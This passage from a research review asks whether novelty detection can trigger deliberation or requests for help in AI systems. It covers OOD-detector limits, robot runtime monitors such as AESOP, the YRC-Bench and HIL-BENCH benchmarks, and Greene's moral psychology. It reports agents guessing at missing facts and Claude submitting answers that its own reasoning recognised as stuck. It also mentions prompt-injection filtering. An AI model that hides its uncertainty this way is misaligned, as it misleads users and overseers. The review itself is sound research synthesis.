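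Suppose a million familiar inputs are equally probable and 10,000 unfamiliar ones are impossible. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the unfamiliar inputs assigns each of them 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. If it spreads the rest evenly over the familiar inputs, each gets 0.99/1,000,000, which is slightly less. The model therefore ranks every unfamiliar input as more probable than every familiar one, even though it places 99% of its probability correctly.

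Researchers have proposed many repairs. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several of them on a model trained on small pictures of clothing. The table gives AUROCs for the raw likelihood and two repairs: a ratio of two likelihoods, and a correction for how compressible the picture is.

| New images | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Compression correction |
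|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| Scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

An AUROC of 0.165 means the ranking is mostly backwards. Both repairs work on the digits but score close to chance on images that the raw likelihood handled almost perfectly. The best repair in the comparison scored at least 0.96 on all eight collections it covered, so the likelihood problem may be fixable. But that result comes from one model of very simple pictures, and the other repairs also scored well on some collections.

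### How the encoding decides what is rare

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that eliminating model error would not solve the problem, because even a perfect model's probability densities depend on how the data are encoded.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers *x* between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*. Values near 0 are rare, since the density is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9. A detector that flags inputs with a density of 0.2 or less flags every value up to 0.1, which is 1% of familiar inputs.

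Now record each input as its square, *z* = *x*². No information is lost, since taking the square root recovers *x*. To find the new density, divide the old one by the rate at which the encoding stretches the scale:

*p*(*z*) = 2*x* / (d*z*/d*x*) = 2*x* / 2*x* = 1.

The density is now 1 everywhere, so the detector flags nothing. Squaring squeezed the rare values, which make up 1% of cases, from the interval between 0 and 0.1 into the interval between 0 and 0.01, exactly cancelling their low density. Typicality doesn't help either, because every point of a uniform distribution is equally typical.

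Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, one can construct a reversible encoding that gives each point almost any density, including densities that reverse the points' original ranking. They argue that whether a case is anomalous should not depend on the choice of encoding. If so, density alone cannot determine which cases are anomalous, and a detector that uses it relies on the unstated assumption that its encoding is the right one.

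Zhang and colleagues reply that re-encoding cannot hide an input that is impossible under the familiar distribution. In the example, a value of 1.2 becomes 1.44, which is still outside the range of familiar inputs. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight random noise in the pixels makes every picture possible in principle, so one should not count on a clean separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Who is right depends on whether real unfamiliar inputs are impossible under the familiar distribution or only very improbable, and Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test this.

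The squaring trick does not carry over directly to text, because text consists of discrete symbols, which have probabilities instead of densities. Le Lan and Dinh point out that similar choices remain, such as how to split text into tokens and which expressions to treat as the same. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, any one dog breed is 100 times less probable than any one cat breed. Every dog then looks far more unusual than every cat, unless somebody decides that breed doesn't matter.

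### What no detector can do

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on detectors that compute a score from a single input. Even if the score is based on exact knowledge of the familiar distribution, there are other distributions on which the detector does no better than random guessing, provided that inputs with the same score can differ. At every threshold, it flags inputs from these distributions at the same rate as familiar ones.

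For example, a fair die lands on each face with probability 1/6. A loaded die that always lands on six has a different distribution, but each of its rolls also has probability 1/6 under the fair die's distribution. A score based on that probability cannot tell the two dice apart.

The theorem shows that every detector of this kind has blind spots, so none can beat chance against all possible novelty. It does not show that detection fails against every new distribution, or against any particular one that a system is likely to meet. It also applies only to judging one input at a time. A hundred sixes in a row would expose the loaded die, but an assistant has to decide whether to deliberate on each request as it arrives.

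Getting around the theorem requires specifying what the new inputs might be like. Li and colleagues note that the probability that an input is new depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | new) / *p*(*x*), not on *p*(*x*) alone. In one of their examples, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new values follow one of the same width centred on 2. The values 3 and −3 are equally improbable under the familiar curve, so they get the same likelihood score. But the ratio, exp(2*x* − 2), is about 55 at 3 and 0.0003 at −3, so only 3 is good evidence of novelty.

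Re-encoding the data also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the stretching factor multiplies both densities and cancels out. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, therefore defend likelihood ratios as a principled method, not just a patch. But someone has to supply the second distribution, and if they guess wrong, the detector may miss the novelty it encounters.

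### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers conclude that unfamiliarity is the wrong target. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches a model's wrong outputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct,

{*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

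where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) the right one. An ideal monitor rejects everything outside that set and nothing inside it.

One reason for the change is that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by increasing factors, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any cutoff for calling the images unfamiliar is arbitrary, but each answer is clearly right or wrong.

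They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, using their knowledge of which test images were familiar and which were new. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two networks for each set. In most of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct answers in those tests.

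The 7% figure depends on the mix of images in the tests. If new inputs are rarer in practice than in the tests, a larger share of errors will fall on familiar inputs, and a novelty detector will miss more of them. So even if premise 2 were completely true, the trigger would not prevent fast judgment's errors on familiar cases.

Guérin and colleagues also recommend fitting a monitor only on training examples that the model gets right. In their test, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without making rejections noticeably less accurate. The gain is small, but it supports the earlier point that the care home's reference distribution should exclude incident logs that the assistant mishandled.

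Work on automated aircraft landing has taken up the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes novelty detection as "at best, a rough proxy" for errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether an image activates the internal features that the model's prediction is known to rely on. If it doesn't, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence.

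Judging a monitor by errors requires knowing the correct answers. Image collections include them as labels, but for a request such as the deputy manager's, someone would first have to establish what the right response was.

### Where detectors do well

Although no detector works against everything, defenders of novelty detection can point to good results on shifts that matter in practice. Detectors are very reliable when new inputs are obviously different. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses models that handle both images and text, reports AUROCs above 0.995 on distant shifts. The method uses a list of possible outlier classes, so general knowledge provides the guess about new inputs that a detector needs under the impossibility theorem.

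Unfamiliarity can also coincide with serious errors. Hofmann and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". A detector that flagged the CNN articles as unfamiliar would have been a useful trigger for deliberation.

Engineers can better estimate how much a detector will catch when they know which shift to expect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that engineers have no representative sample of unknown inputs, so they cannot say what share of those a detector will catch. For a known shift, they can calculate a minimum. Suppose half of all the uses for which a vehicle component was not designed occur because the vehicle has left Germany, and a location check recognises 99% of those cases. The check then catches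 at least 49.5% of all uses outside the design.

Several popular tests of these detectors have also turned out to be faulty. *In or Out?* reports that more than half the pictures in some collections of supposedly new images contain objects from the familiar ImageNet classes. A detector that correctly accepts such a picture as familiar is marked wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test that counted a class from the training data as new. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

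The defenders can fairly complain that these faults can make detectors look worse than they are. But the faults do not explain the case of the dogs, which were absent from the network's training data. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn of the opposite error, that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for general progress because the term "out-of-distribution" covers several kinds of shift.

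### Recent results on language models

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in text. They tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, confidence scores also accepted about 95% of pairs from a collection based on image captions, so they did not separate the two collections. The scores accepted 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a set of questions about Wikipedia. The caption pairs pose the same task as the familiar ones, so accepting them does harm only where BART gets them wrong.

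Perplexity has better support as a measure of novelty for language models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested it on OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that a statement's perplexity closely tracks how often its word sequences occur in that text. The paper then used perplexity to study how well a model's internal activity separates true statements from false ones, and concluded that this separation relies on superficial resemblance to familiar text. That finding favours using statistical novelty as a trigger for deliberation, because it links unfamiliar wording to less reliable knowledge.

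But low perplexity doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for a class of language models. If a model predicts some sufficiently long sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite assigning it very low perplexity. Like the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, this result shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

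*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) describes a failure in which models trained to follow instructions gave much thinner answers when told to avoid commas or the word "the". Under the model before instruction training, full answers that obeyed the rule were about as probable as ordinary prose, and the thin answers were no more probable than the full ones. Improbable text therefore did not cause the failure. However, the paper measured the probability of the answers, so a detector that scored the requests might still have flagged the odd instruction.

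High perplexity can be equally misleading. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) considers a filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts, and notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A filter that uses one threshold for all topics could raise many false alarms on ordinary technical work.

Style affects perplexity too. AI-text detectors often treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, and *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that this wrongly flags formal prose by human writers. Using a likelihood ratio to compare each text's likelihood with the likelihood expected of human writing removed the error. This correction was possible because the researchers knew which alternative to compare against.

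*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) defines a shift relative to the internal mechanism by which a model performs a task, rather than relative to the training data, because even with access to those data, nobody knows which of their features the model uses in its predictions. It then uses that mechanism to predict how the model will behave on reworded or misspelt prompts. Like the landing monitors, this method requires a task specified in advance and a model whose internals can be inspected.

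## Experiments in which unfamiliar inputs trigger reasoning or a request for help

A detector that misses some unfamiliar inputs can still be a useful trigger if slower reasoning helps on the inputs it flags. Robotics engineers have tested this most directly, because a moving robot often has to react before a large language model can finish reasoning. Other researchers have tested when a game-playing agent should hand control to an expert and whether software agents ask a person for information they lack.

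These experiments measure crashes, missed landing sites, lost game points and failed software tests. None measures moral novelty. They provide evidence about whether a detector can find unfamiliar cases (premise 2) and whether deliberation improves the response to them (premise 4), but they cannot support the claim that the detector measures the kind of similarity that matters morally (premise 3).

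### How AESOP gives a robot time to think

AESOP, the robot system that Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs a fast detector with a slow reasoner. On a drone, it works as follows:

1. Before the flight, engineers collect scenes in which the drone behaved safely. An embedding model turns a text description of each scene into an embedding, and the system stores it.
2. During the flight, an object detector lists what the camera sees. The system embeds that list too and compares it with the most similar stored scenes.
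3. The system flags the new scene if it scores above the 95th percentile of the stored scenes.
4. After a flag, the drone keeps several safe routes open, usually by slowing down, while a large language model reads the scene description.
5. The language model decides whether the anomaly is a hazard. The drone then either continues its task or flies to the fallback site that the model chose, such as an open field.

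Step 4 is needed because a drone that flies on as usual may be unable to reach a safe site by the time the answer arrives. Let *K* be the largest number of control steps that the language model may take to answer. The planner works out a route to each fallback site but requires all the routes to start with the same *K* control inputs:

*u*ₖ(*i*) = *u*ₖ(*j*) for *k* = 1, …, *K* and any two sites *i* and *j*.

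The drone can fly this shared stretch without committing to a site. Sinha and colleagues prove that it then reaches the chosen site within a fixed time after the alarm. They assume that the language model answers in time, that the planner's model of the drone is accurate, and that suitable routes existed at the start.

In one test, a real drone had to land on a red box surrounded by clutter. A keyboard on the ground set off the detector because the stored scenes didn't include one, and the language model correctly continued the landing. When another drone was already on the red box, the language model sent the landing drone to a different box. Both scenes were unusual, but only the second was a hazard. In this design, the detector flags unusual scenes and the language model judges whether they matter.

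### How well the detector and the reasoner worked

Sinha and colleagues tested the detector mainly on written scenes. The hardest set contained 18,400 scenes from an air taxi's flights. A detector built on MPNet, an embedding model with about 110 million parameters, distinguished normal scenes from unusual ones with 93% accuracy. One built on Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, reached 94%. GPT-4 reached 75% when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned step by step.

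The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because the detectors could check each scene against a store of normal ones and GPT-4 could not. Sinha and colleagues considered it unreasonable to give GPT-4 that store, partly because it could take in only a limited amount of text. A small model with relevant examples therefore outperformed a large one without them. The examples also had to be varied, because a detector with too few kinds of normal object in its store could mistake a dangerous flock of birds for an ordinary flying bird.

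In a separate test, language models received only unusual air-taxi scenes and had to decide whether to continue or fall back. Some scenes contained a hazard, such as a fighter jet, while others contained something harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path.

| Model | Hazards recognised | Harmless anomalies treated as hazards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct answer | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
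| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.90 because the model recognised many more hazards, although it also overreacted slightly more often. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo overreacted less but missed more hazards. On simpler warehouse scenes, GPT-4 was already right every time without reasoning step by step.

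This is good evidence for premise 4 when the flagged cases are physical hazards and somebody has labelled the right answers. But the models date from 2023, and reasoning may benefit current models more or less.

In 500 simulated flights, AESOP's planner always reached the fallback site that the language model chose. A planner that kept routes open but ignored the model's delay reached the chosen site in 23% of flights, and one that planned a route only after the answer arrived did so in 15%. These rates count every arrival at the chosen site, whether or not the choice was right.

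The simulation also gave the language model only 1.5 seconds to respond. When Sinha and colleagues timed real queries from the drone's computer, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average to reason step by step, and GPT-3.5 Turbo took about 3 seconds. The 90% accuracy and the 100% recovery rate therefore don't show that one system could achieve both.

### How often the alarm goes off

AESOP can check a scene about ten times a second. If the checks were independent and 5% of normal scenes were flagged, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. In practice, false alarms would cluster because successive scenes look alike, but a system that checks continuously still needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check than one that judges occasional requests.

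Mahato and Ren (2026) demonstrate the problem with a simulated robot arm in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. Their monitor looks for internal activity that precedes failure instead of scoring novelty. It ranked the moments before a failure above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972, but with a threshold at the 95th percentile, it still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with unaltered camera images. The AUROC may also overstate the monitor's performance, because the tests reused the tasks and starting positions on which Mahato and Ren had fitted it.

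False alarms can also come from the embedding. Sinha and colleagues embedded a simulated car's camera images directly with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The detector flagged 5% of normal scenes when its store covered the test routes, but 57% when the store came only from other routes. Slight visual differences between streets were enough to trigger false alarms. Detectors that embedded lists of the objects in view did not have this problem, because ordinary streets produce similar lists.

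### Successors to AESOP

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, places AESOP among many systems in which a fast layer acts and a slow model supervises. It concludes that checks that run at the speed of the controls must require little computation and be fixed in advance, while slower judgments can come later if the fast layer can tolerate the delay.

Some of AESOP's designers have since built FORTRESS, a system that does much of its reasoning before an alarm (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). A language model lists ways in which things could go wrong, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature", and FORTRESS embeds these phrases. After an alarm, it treats a place as dangerous if the place's description is much closer to one of the phrases than descriptions of safe scenes are. It can therefore treat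 a ladder as safe but avoid a person standing on one.

The danger check takes about a hundredth of a second, and planning a route takes a little over a second. FORTRESS identified dangerous scenes with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on dangerous scenes) of 0.97 for boats and 0.90 for both road vehicles and a walking robot. Three language models that reasoned about each scene on the spot scored between 0.61 and 0.87. But FORTRESS's figures use the best embedding model for each setting, and the one that scored 0.97 on boats scored only 0.73 on the walking robot.

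FORTRESS still relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, but it changes the comparison that follows, measuring closeness to named dangers instead of distance from familiar scenes. Its weakness is that a person or model has to identify the danger beforehand.

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) adapted AESOP's design to small autonomous vessels, which must stay safe until a human operator takes over. They tested language models on 40 harbour scenes containing a fire, a sign, a person in the water or a flag warning of divers. GPT-5 graded every model's answers, including its own, against people's descriptions of the danger and the right response. GPT-5's own answers scored 0.833 with minimal reasoning, which took 7 seconds, and 0.866 with extensive reasoning, which took 59 seconds. With so few scenes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

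The weakest answers mostly concerned small details. About 64% of answers on the diver flags fell in the lowest quarter of scores, compared with 1% on fires. Slower models tended to do better on the flags, which suggests that extra reasoning helps most when the danger is easy to overlook.

Christensen and colleagues held that these scenes had no single correct response, so they asked at least 11 people to judge the possible manoeuvres. The system's choice was acceptable to people in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for staying put and 50% for always steering to starboard. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing contested judgment, but it only covered decisions about steering a boat. In the trial on the water, the researchers raised the alert by hand, so the trial did not test the trigger.

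Two other studies identify limits of the fast and slow parts. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) tested AESOP's detector on 240 runs of a real robotic crane, with faults such as weakened motors and knocks to the load. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector catches many faults with few false alarms. AESOP's detector scored 0.47 with precise motion tracking and 0.24 with cameras alone, compared with 0.17 for a random signal. A method that compared the crane's movements with a physics simulation scored 0.77 with precise tracking. Embeddings of a scene's meaning change very little when a motor runs slightly slow.

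A flag only ensures that the slow reasoner examines a case, and the reasoner may still misjudge it. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a monitor for laboratory robots in which a model that reads images reported nonexistent failures in low-contrast pictures and missed real ones because it focused on the wrong frame.

### When an agent should hand control to an expert

A system that detects an unfamiliar input can also hand control to a more capable one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". It has 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A "novice" program has mastered an easier or different version of each task, and an "expert" program has mastered the version used in the test. At every step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts.

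The designer of the policy cannot practise with the expert or on the test version. Using the expert also reduces the reward, and Danesh and colleagues varied the size of this penalty. At the highest penalty, leaving everything to the expert earns a reward of about zero, so a good policy must call for help only when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

They compared 23 methods and over 2,600 policies. One family of methods called on the expert when the novice was unsure of its next action, as measured by scores such as the probability of its top action or the gap in probability between its top two. Another used Deep SVDD, an OOD detector that trains a network to place familiar inputs inside a small sphere and flags inputs that land far from its centre. The confidence scores clearly beat the detector in 10 of the 19 environments.

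A third method called the expert at random, with a probability chosen in advance. No method was best in more than three environments, and random calling was best in several. In those environments, the more elaborate signals were no better than chance for deciding when to call the expert.

To diagnose the weakness, Danesh and colleagues separated proposing candidate policies from selecting among them. Selection is hard without the expert, so they evaluated the candidates on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained novice in place of the novice and the real novice in place of the expert. Selecting with perfect knowledge of test performance instead changed little in most environments, but using candidates trained on the test itself improved results substantially in 10 of the 19.

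They conclude that the policies they considered were limited mainly by their simplicity. A rule that compares one score with one threshold can capture little about when help is useful. For example, it cannot treat an unfamiliar room as harmless and a familiar-looking ledge as dangerous. This explanation is plausible, but the more complex replacement policies were also trained with the expert on the test tasks, and some of their advantage may have come from that extra information.

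Danesh and colleagues tested only one OOD detector, so the case against OOD detection is also narrower than their headline result suggests. Still, the result agrees with the argument that a monitor should look for likely errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. An agent may cope well with a maze of a new size, in which case calling an expert wastes money.

### When the missing fact is invisible

The robot and game experiments present situations that differ from training in ways a detector might pick up. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) instead tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or made unclear. For example, a user might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying what counts as quick, or give two conflicting instructions. The agents could question a simulated person, who supplied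 a fact only when asked about it specifically.

Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice that facts were missing and ask for them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 91% to 39% on database tasks and from 69% to 9% on programming tasks. The models could do the work but often guessed at missing facts instead of asking.

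An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions. If *P* is the share of questions that were relevant and *R* the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, the score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores about 0.145. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the best score in the study, 0.575, on database tasks.

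Newer models do much better. In late 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80 out of 100 on the Scale Labs leaderboard, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 65. Scale Labs tracks both the share of tasks solved and the quality of the questions, and these scores are higher than the earlier models' overall results on either measure. The original collapse was therefore a weakness of particular models rather than a permanent limit.

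Novelty triggers face a more lasting difficulty, which is that a request can lack a necessary fact without looking unusual. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases, the share of gaps it resolved by asking fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps became apparent only once work had begun. A detector that scores each request on arrival would therefore have little to detect. Trinh and colleagues did not test such a detector, so the number of gaps it would catch is unknown.

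The care home's incident log is a similar case. The assistant has reason to stop only if it considers that both dates might be right, and then it should ask.

Models also did not always act on a gap they had recognised. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, yet it submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often reasoned from a false assumption without noticing the gap. It is not clear that more time to think would have helped, since Claude had already recognised that it was stuck and the GPT models had nothing prompting them to question their assumptions.

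Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it for each relevant question and for the share of gaps it found, and penalising it for irrelevant questions. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa. The model learned when to ask from whether its questions uncovered something it needed, since the reward did not measure how unusual a request was.

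## What makes a situation morally new

The robots and software agents in these experiments had to notice hazards and missing facts. The trigger's third premise requires a detector to measure morally relevant similarity, so someone has to say what makes one case morally different from another. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene comes close to this question, because his rule for when to reason is based on the idea of an unfamiliar moral problem.

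### Greene's "cognitive miracles"

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene compares the mind to a camera. The automatic settings are quick, often emotional responses, and the manual mode is conscious reasoning. Greene argues that the automatic settings work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through evolution (a fear of snakes), culture (a fear of guns in someone never harmed by one) or personal experience (a fear of hot stoves after touching one).

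Greene calls a problem "unfamiliar*", with an asterisk to mark the technical sense, if people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of it. His examples include climate change, global terrorism and global poverty. Without that experience, it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people's instincts about the problem were reliably good. He therefore argues that people should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning when they face unfamiliar* moral problems, which he calls the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. He also accepts the odd implication that some people with abnormal emotional responses, perhaps psychopaths, can be expected to make better decisions than healthy people in some cases.

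Applying the principle requires some view about what matters. Greene holds that the principle presupposes nothing about what is morally good or bad, but that is true only of its wording. Suppose a care worker has comforted hundreds of frightened residents and now considers giving one of them, who has dementia, a lifelike robot cat. Her experience is adequate if only comfort matters, but it may not be if it also matters that the resident will believe the cat is alive.

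Greene then argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Much of his evidence comes from two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge case, saving the five means pushing a man into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. Greene attributes the approval to reasoning and the disapproval to automatic emotion. Since he thinks both cases are unfamiliar*, he concludes that people should distrust the instinct against pushing.

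That argument needs a clean division between emotional and reasoning processes, but brain scans provide only weak evidence for one. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) reports that only one of the six regions in Greene's emotional network is associated solely with emotion, and Greene also lists that region in his reasoning network. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that such dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but he still finds strong evidence for two distinct processes.

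A trigger for deliberation depends only on the principle about unfamiliar* problems, which could be sound even if consequentialism is false. But the 2023 concession does affect triggers, because it suggests that a judge given more time may not use a different kind of thinking.

### Dale's case against unfamiliarity

Dale mainly argues that philosophers should abandon the idea of unfamiliarity itself. Greene treats driving as unfamiliar* to a learner, but a learner can already judge distances, coordinate hands and eyes and read signs, and has probably ridden in cars for years. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can also teach them to watch for traffic. So every problem is partly familiar. It is also partly new, because even a decision about an ancient disease involves a particular patient, with her own history and finances, and the medicine of the day.

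Dale considers a way to repair the idea but rejects it. On the repaired version, a problem counts as unfamiliar* if its familiar parts combine in a way that takes effortful reasoning to handle. Engineers who build a new car, for example, know its materials and the principles behind it, but the car itself is new. Similarly, people who hear about the footbridge case understand trolleys, killing and rescue, though neither they nor their ancestors have had to make that choice. Dale objects that every decision takes some effort, and he sees no convincing way to say how much effort makes a problem unfamiliar*.

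The missing threshold is a less serious problem than he supposes, because Greene's principle is to rely less on instinct and more on reasoning, which people can do by degrees. A trigger does need a cut-off, but a designer can choose one by weighing the time and effort deliberation takes against the harm errors cause. The driving example is harder to answer, because driving can seem mostly old or mostly new depending on which of its parts one counts, and Greene gives no rule for counting them.

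Dale also argues that familiarity varies too much between people for anyone to make a general list of unfamiliar problems. The daughter of climate scientists grows up thinking about climate change, which her friend has hardly considered. If each person instead has to judge which problems are unfamiliar to her, she must know how well her instincts suit each problem, and people are poor at understanding their own mental states.

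The point about self-knowledge is strong, but the one about variety partly confuses information with practice. Greene asks for experience that has corrected people's responses by trial and error. The scientists' daughter may have heard a great deal about climate policy, but she has never seen how even one choice turns out over a century. Variety matters more for something like care of the dying, where some nurses have seen hundreds of deaths and others have seen none.

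### Disagreement and conflict between groups

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, identifies two signs in Greene's work that a problem is unfamiliar*: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the non-moral facts. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes, *Cognitive Miracles*, Greene argues that if two parties have the facts and still disagree, at least one party's instincts are probably wrong. Unless they can reliably tell whose, he concludes, both should distrust their instincts.

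Dale replies that people disagree about familiar problems too. Parents, for example, have presumably always argued about how strict to be. Agreement is an equally poor sign that a problem is familiar. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, reports that people from a wide range of cultures typically judge pushing the man off the footbridge to be worse than flipping the switch, yet he thinks instinct is untrustworthy in cases like the footbridge.

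Dale also considers defining the term using a distinction from Greene's book *Moral Tribes*. "Me versus Us" problems pit a person's interests against those of her group, while "Us versus Them" problems arise between groups. Evolution may have prepared people to cooperate within groups but not between them, so conflicts between groups might be the unfamiliar* ones. Dale objects that culture also shapes instincts, and that most cultures today have their own ways of thinking about global problems.

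Greene's 2017 article better explains why instincts fail in conflicts between groups. He argues that a good instinct requires both good data and a good trainer. The data are good if the cases a person learned from represent those she will face. Fishing in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not to ice fish in Manitoba. The trainer, which can be any source of feedback, is good if it rewards what the learner ultimately values; a fishing instructor, for example, must know which fish are worth catching.

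The main problem in conflicts between groups is that people's experience has trained them badly. For example, a person's neighbours may reward one opinion about climate change and punish another. She has plenty of experience with the subject, but she has learned from it to agree with her neighbours.

"Inadequate experience" therefore covers two faults. People may never have encountered a certain kind of case, or they may have encountered many and received poor feedback. Only a lack of cases makes a problem new. Disagreement can result from either fault, so it is a limited sign of novelty. Even a trigger that detected novelty reliably would not address poor feedback.

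### Instincts that carry over to new cases

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more favourable view of instinct. In a 2014 article, he describes a defence lawyer who senses that her careful, detached style is losing the jury. She drops it, speaks with feeling and wins. She has never faced this exact situation, but years of dealing with people have trained her instincts for it.

Greene agrees that learning can produce subtle instincts but says they are only as good as the data and the training. He points out that the same sensitivity could help a prosecutor exploit the jury's racial prejudice. Railton also says that learned responses will be biased if the experience behind them is biased, so the two philosophers differ mainly in emphasis.

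Greene illustrates the limits of habit with an experiment on rats. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, remove the rat from the cage, feed it until it wants no more, and put it back. Under some conditions, the rat resumes pressing although it no longer wants the food. It has attached a value to the act of pressing instead of working out what pressing will achieve. Greene thinks something similar happens in the footbridge case. People learn to recoil from violence because it usually has terrible results, and they still recoil in this case, where violence by stipulation has the best result.

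Butterfill raises a different difficulty: fast processes sometimes work in situations nobody has met before. Evolution cannot have prepared people for cartoons, yet someone who has never seen one can follow the movements in it. The fast processes that predict how objects move follow simple principles that can be applied to new scenes even though they are false as physics. A later version of *Cognitive Miracles* explains that it would take a miracle for instincts to be reliable in every kind of unfamiliar case, but not in one particular kind.

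This makes Greene's principle hard to apply. We can't tell whether experience was adequate without knowing which principles the fast processes follow, and Butterfill thinks nobody knows this for ethics. He recommends a practical test from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, which is to trust an intuition if past experience was representative of the present case and came with plenty of valid feedback. These conditions are close to Greene's two.

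In *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, Butterfill also shows that whether a moral problem can be unfamiliar depends heavily on what moral instinct is compared to. He notes that fast processes in other domains have built-in limits that expertise does not remove, so an expert can get even an ordinary-seeming case wrong. If moral instinct is like the intuitive grasp of physics, it can be systematically wrong. But on standard views, a speaker's fast judgments about her own language cannot be systematically wrong. If moral instinct is like those judgments, it is hard to explain what an unfamiliar moral problem would be. The case for using novelty as a signal to deliberate therefore assumes that moral instincts can be systematically wrong.

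Lott objects that psychology cannot settle moral questions at all. For example, the doctrine of double effect holds that an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is merely foreseen. A defender of the doctrine must explain why this difference matters. Lott cites the philosopher Warren Quinn, who argued that using people as material for one's plans violates an ideal of community among equals. On this view, the doctrine's credibility depends on whether any defence of it succeeds, not on its psychological origin or whether instinct favours it.

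This is a good objection to Greene's argument for consequentialism, but not to the trigger. Lott accepts that psychological findings can give people an additional reason to ask for a justification, and a trigger is only meant to provide such a reason.

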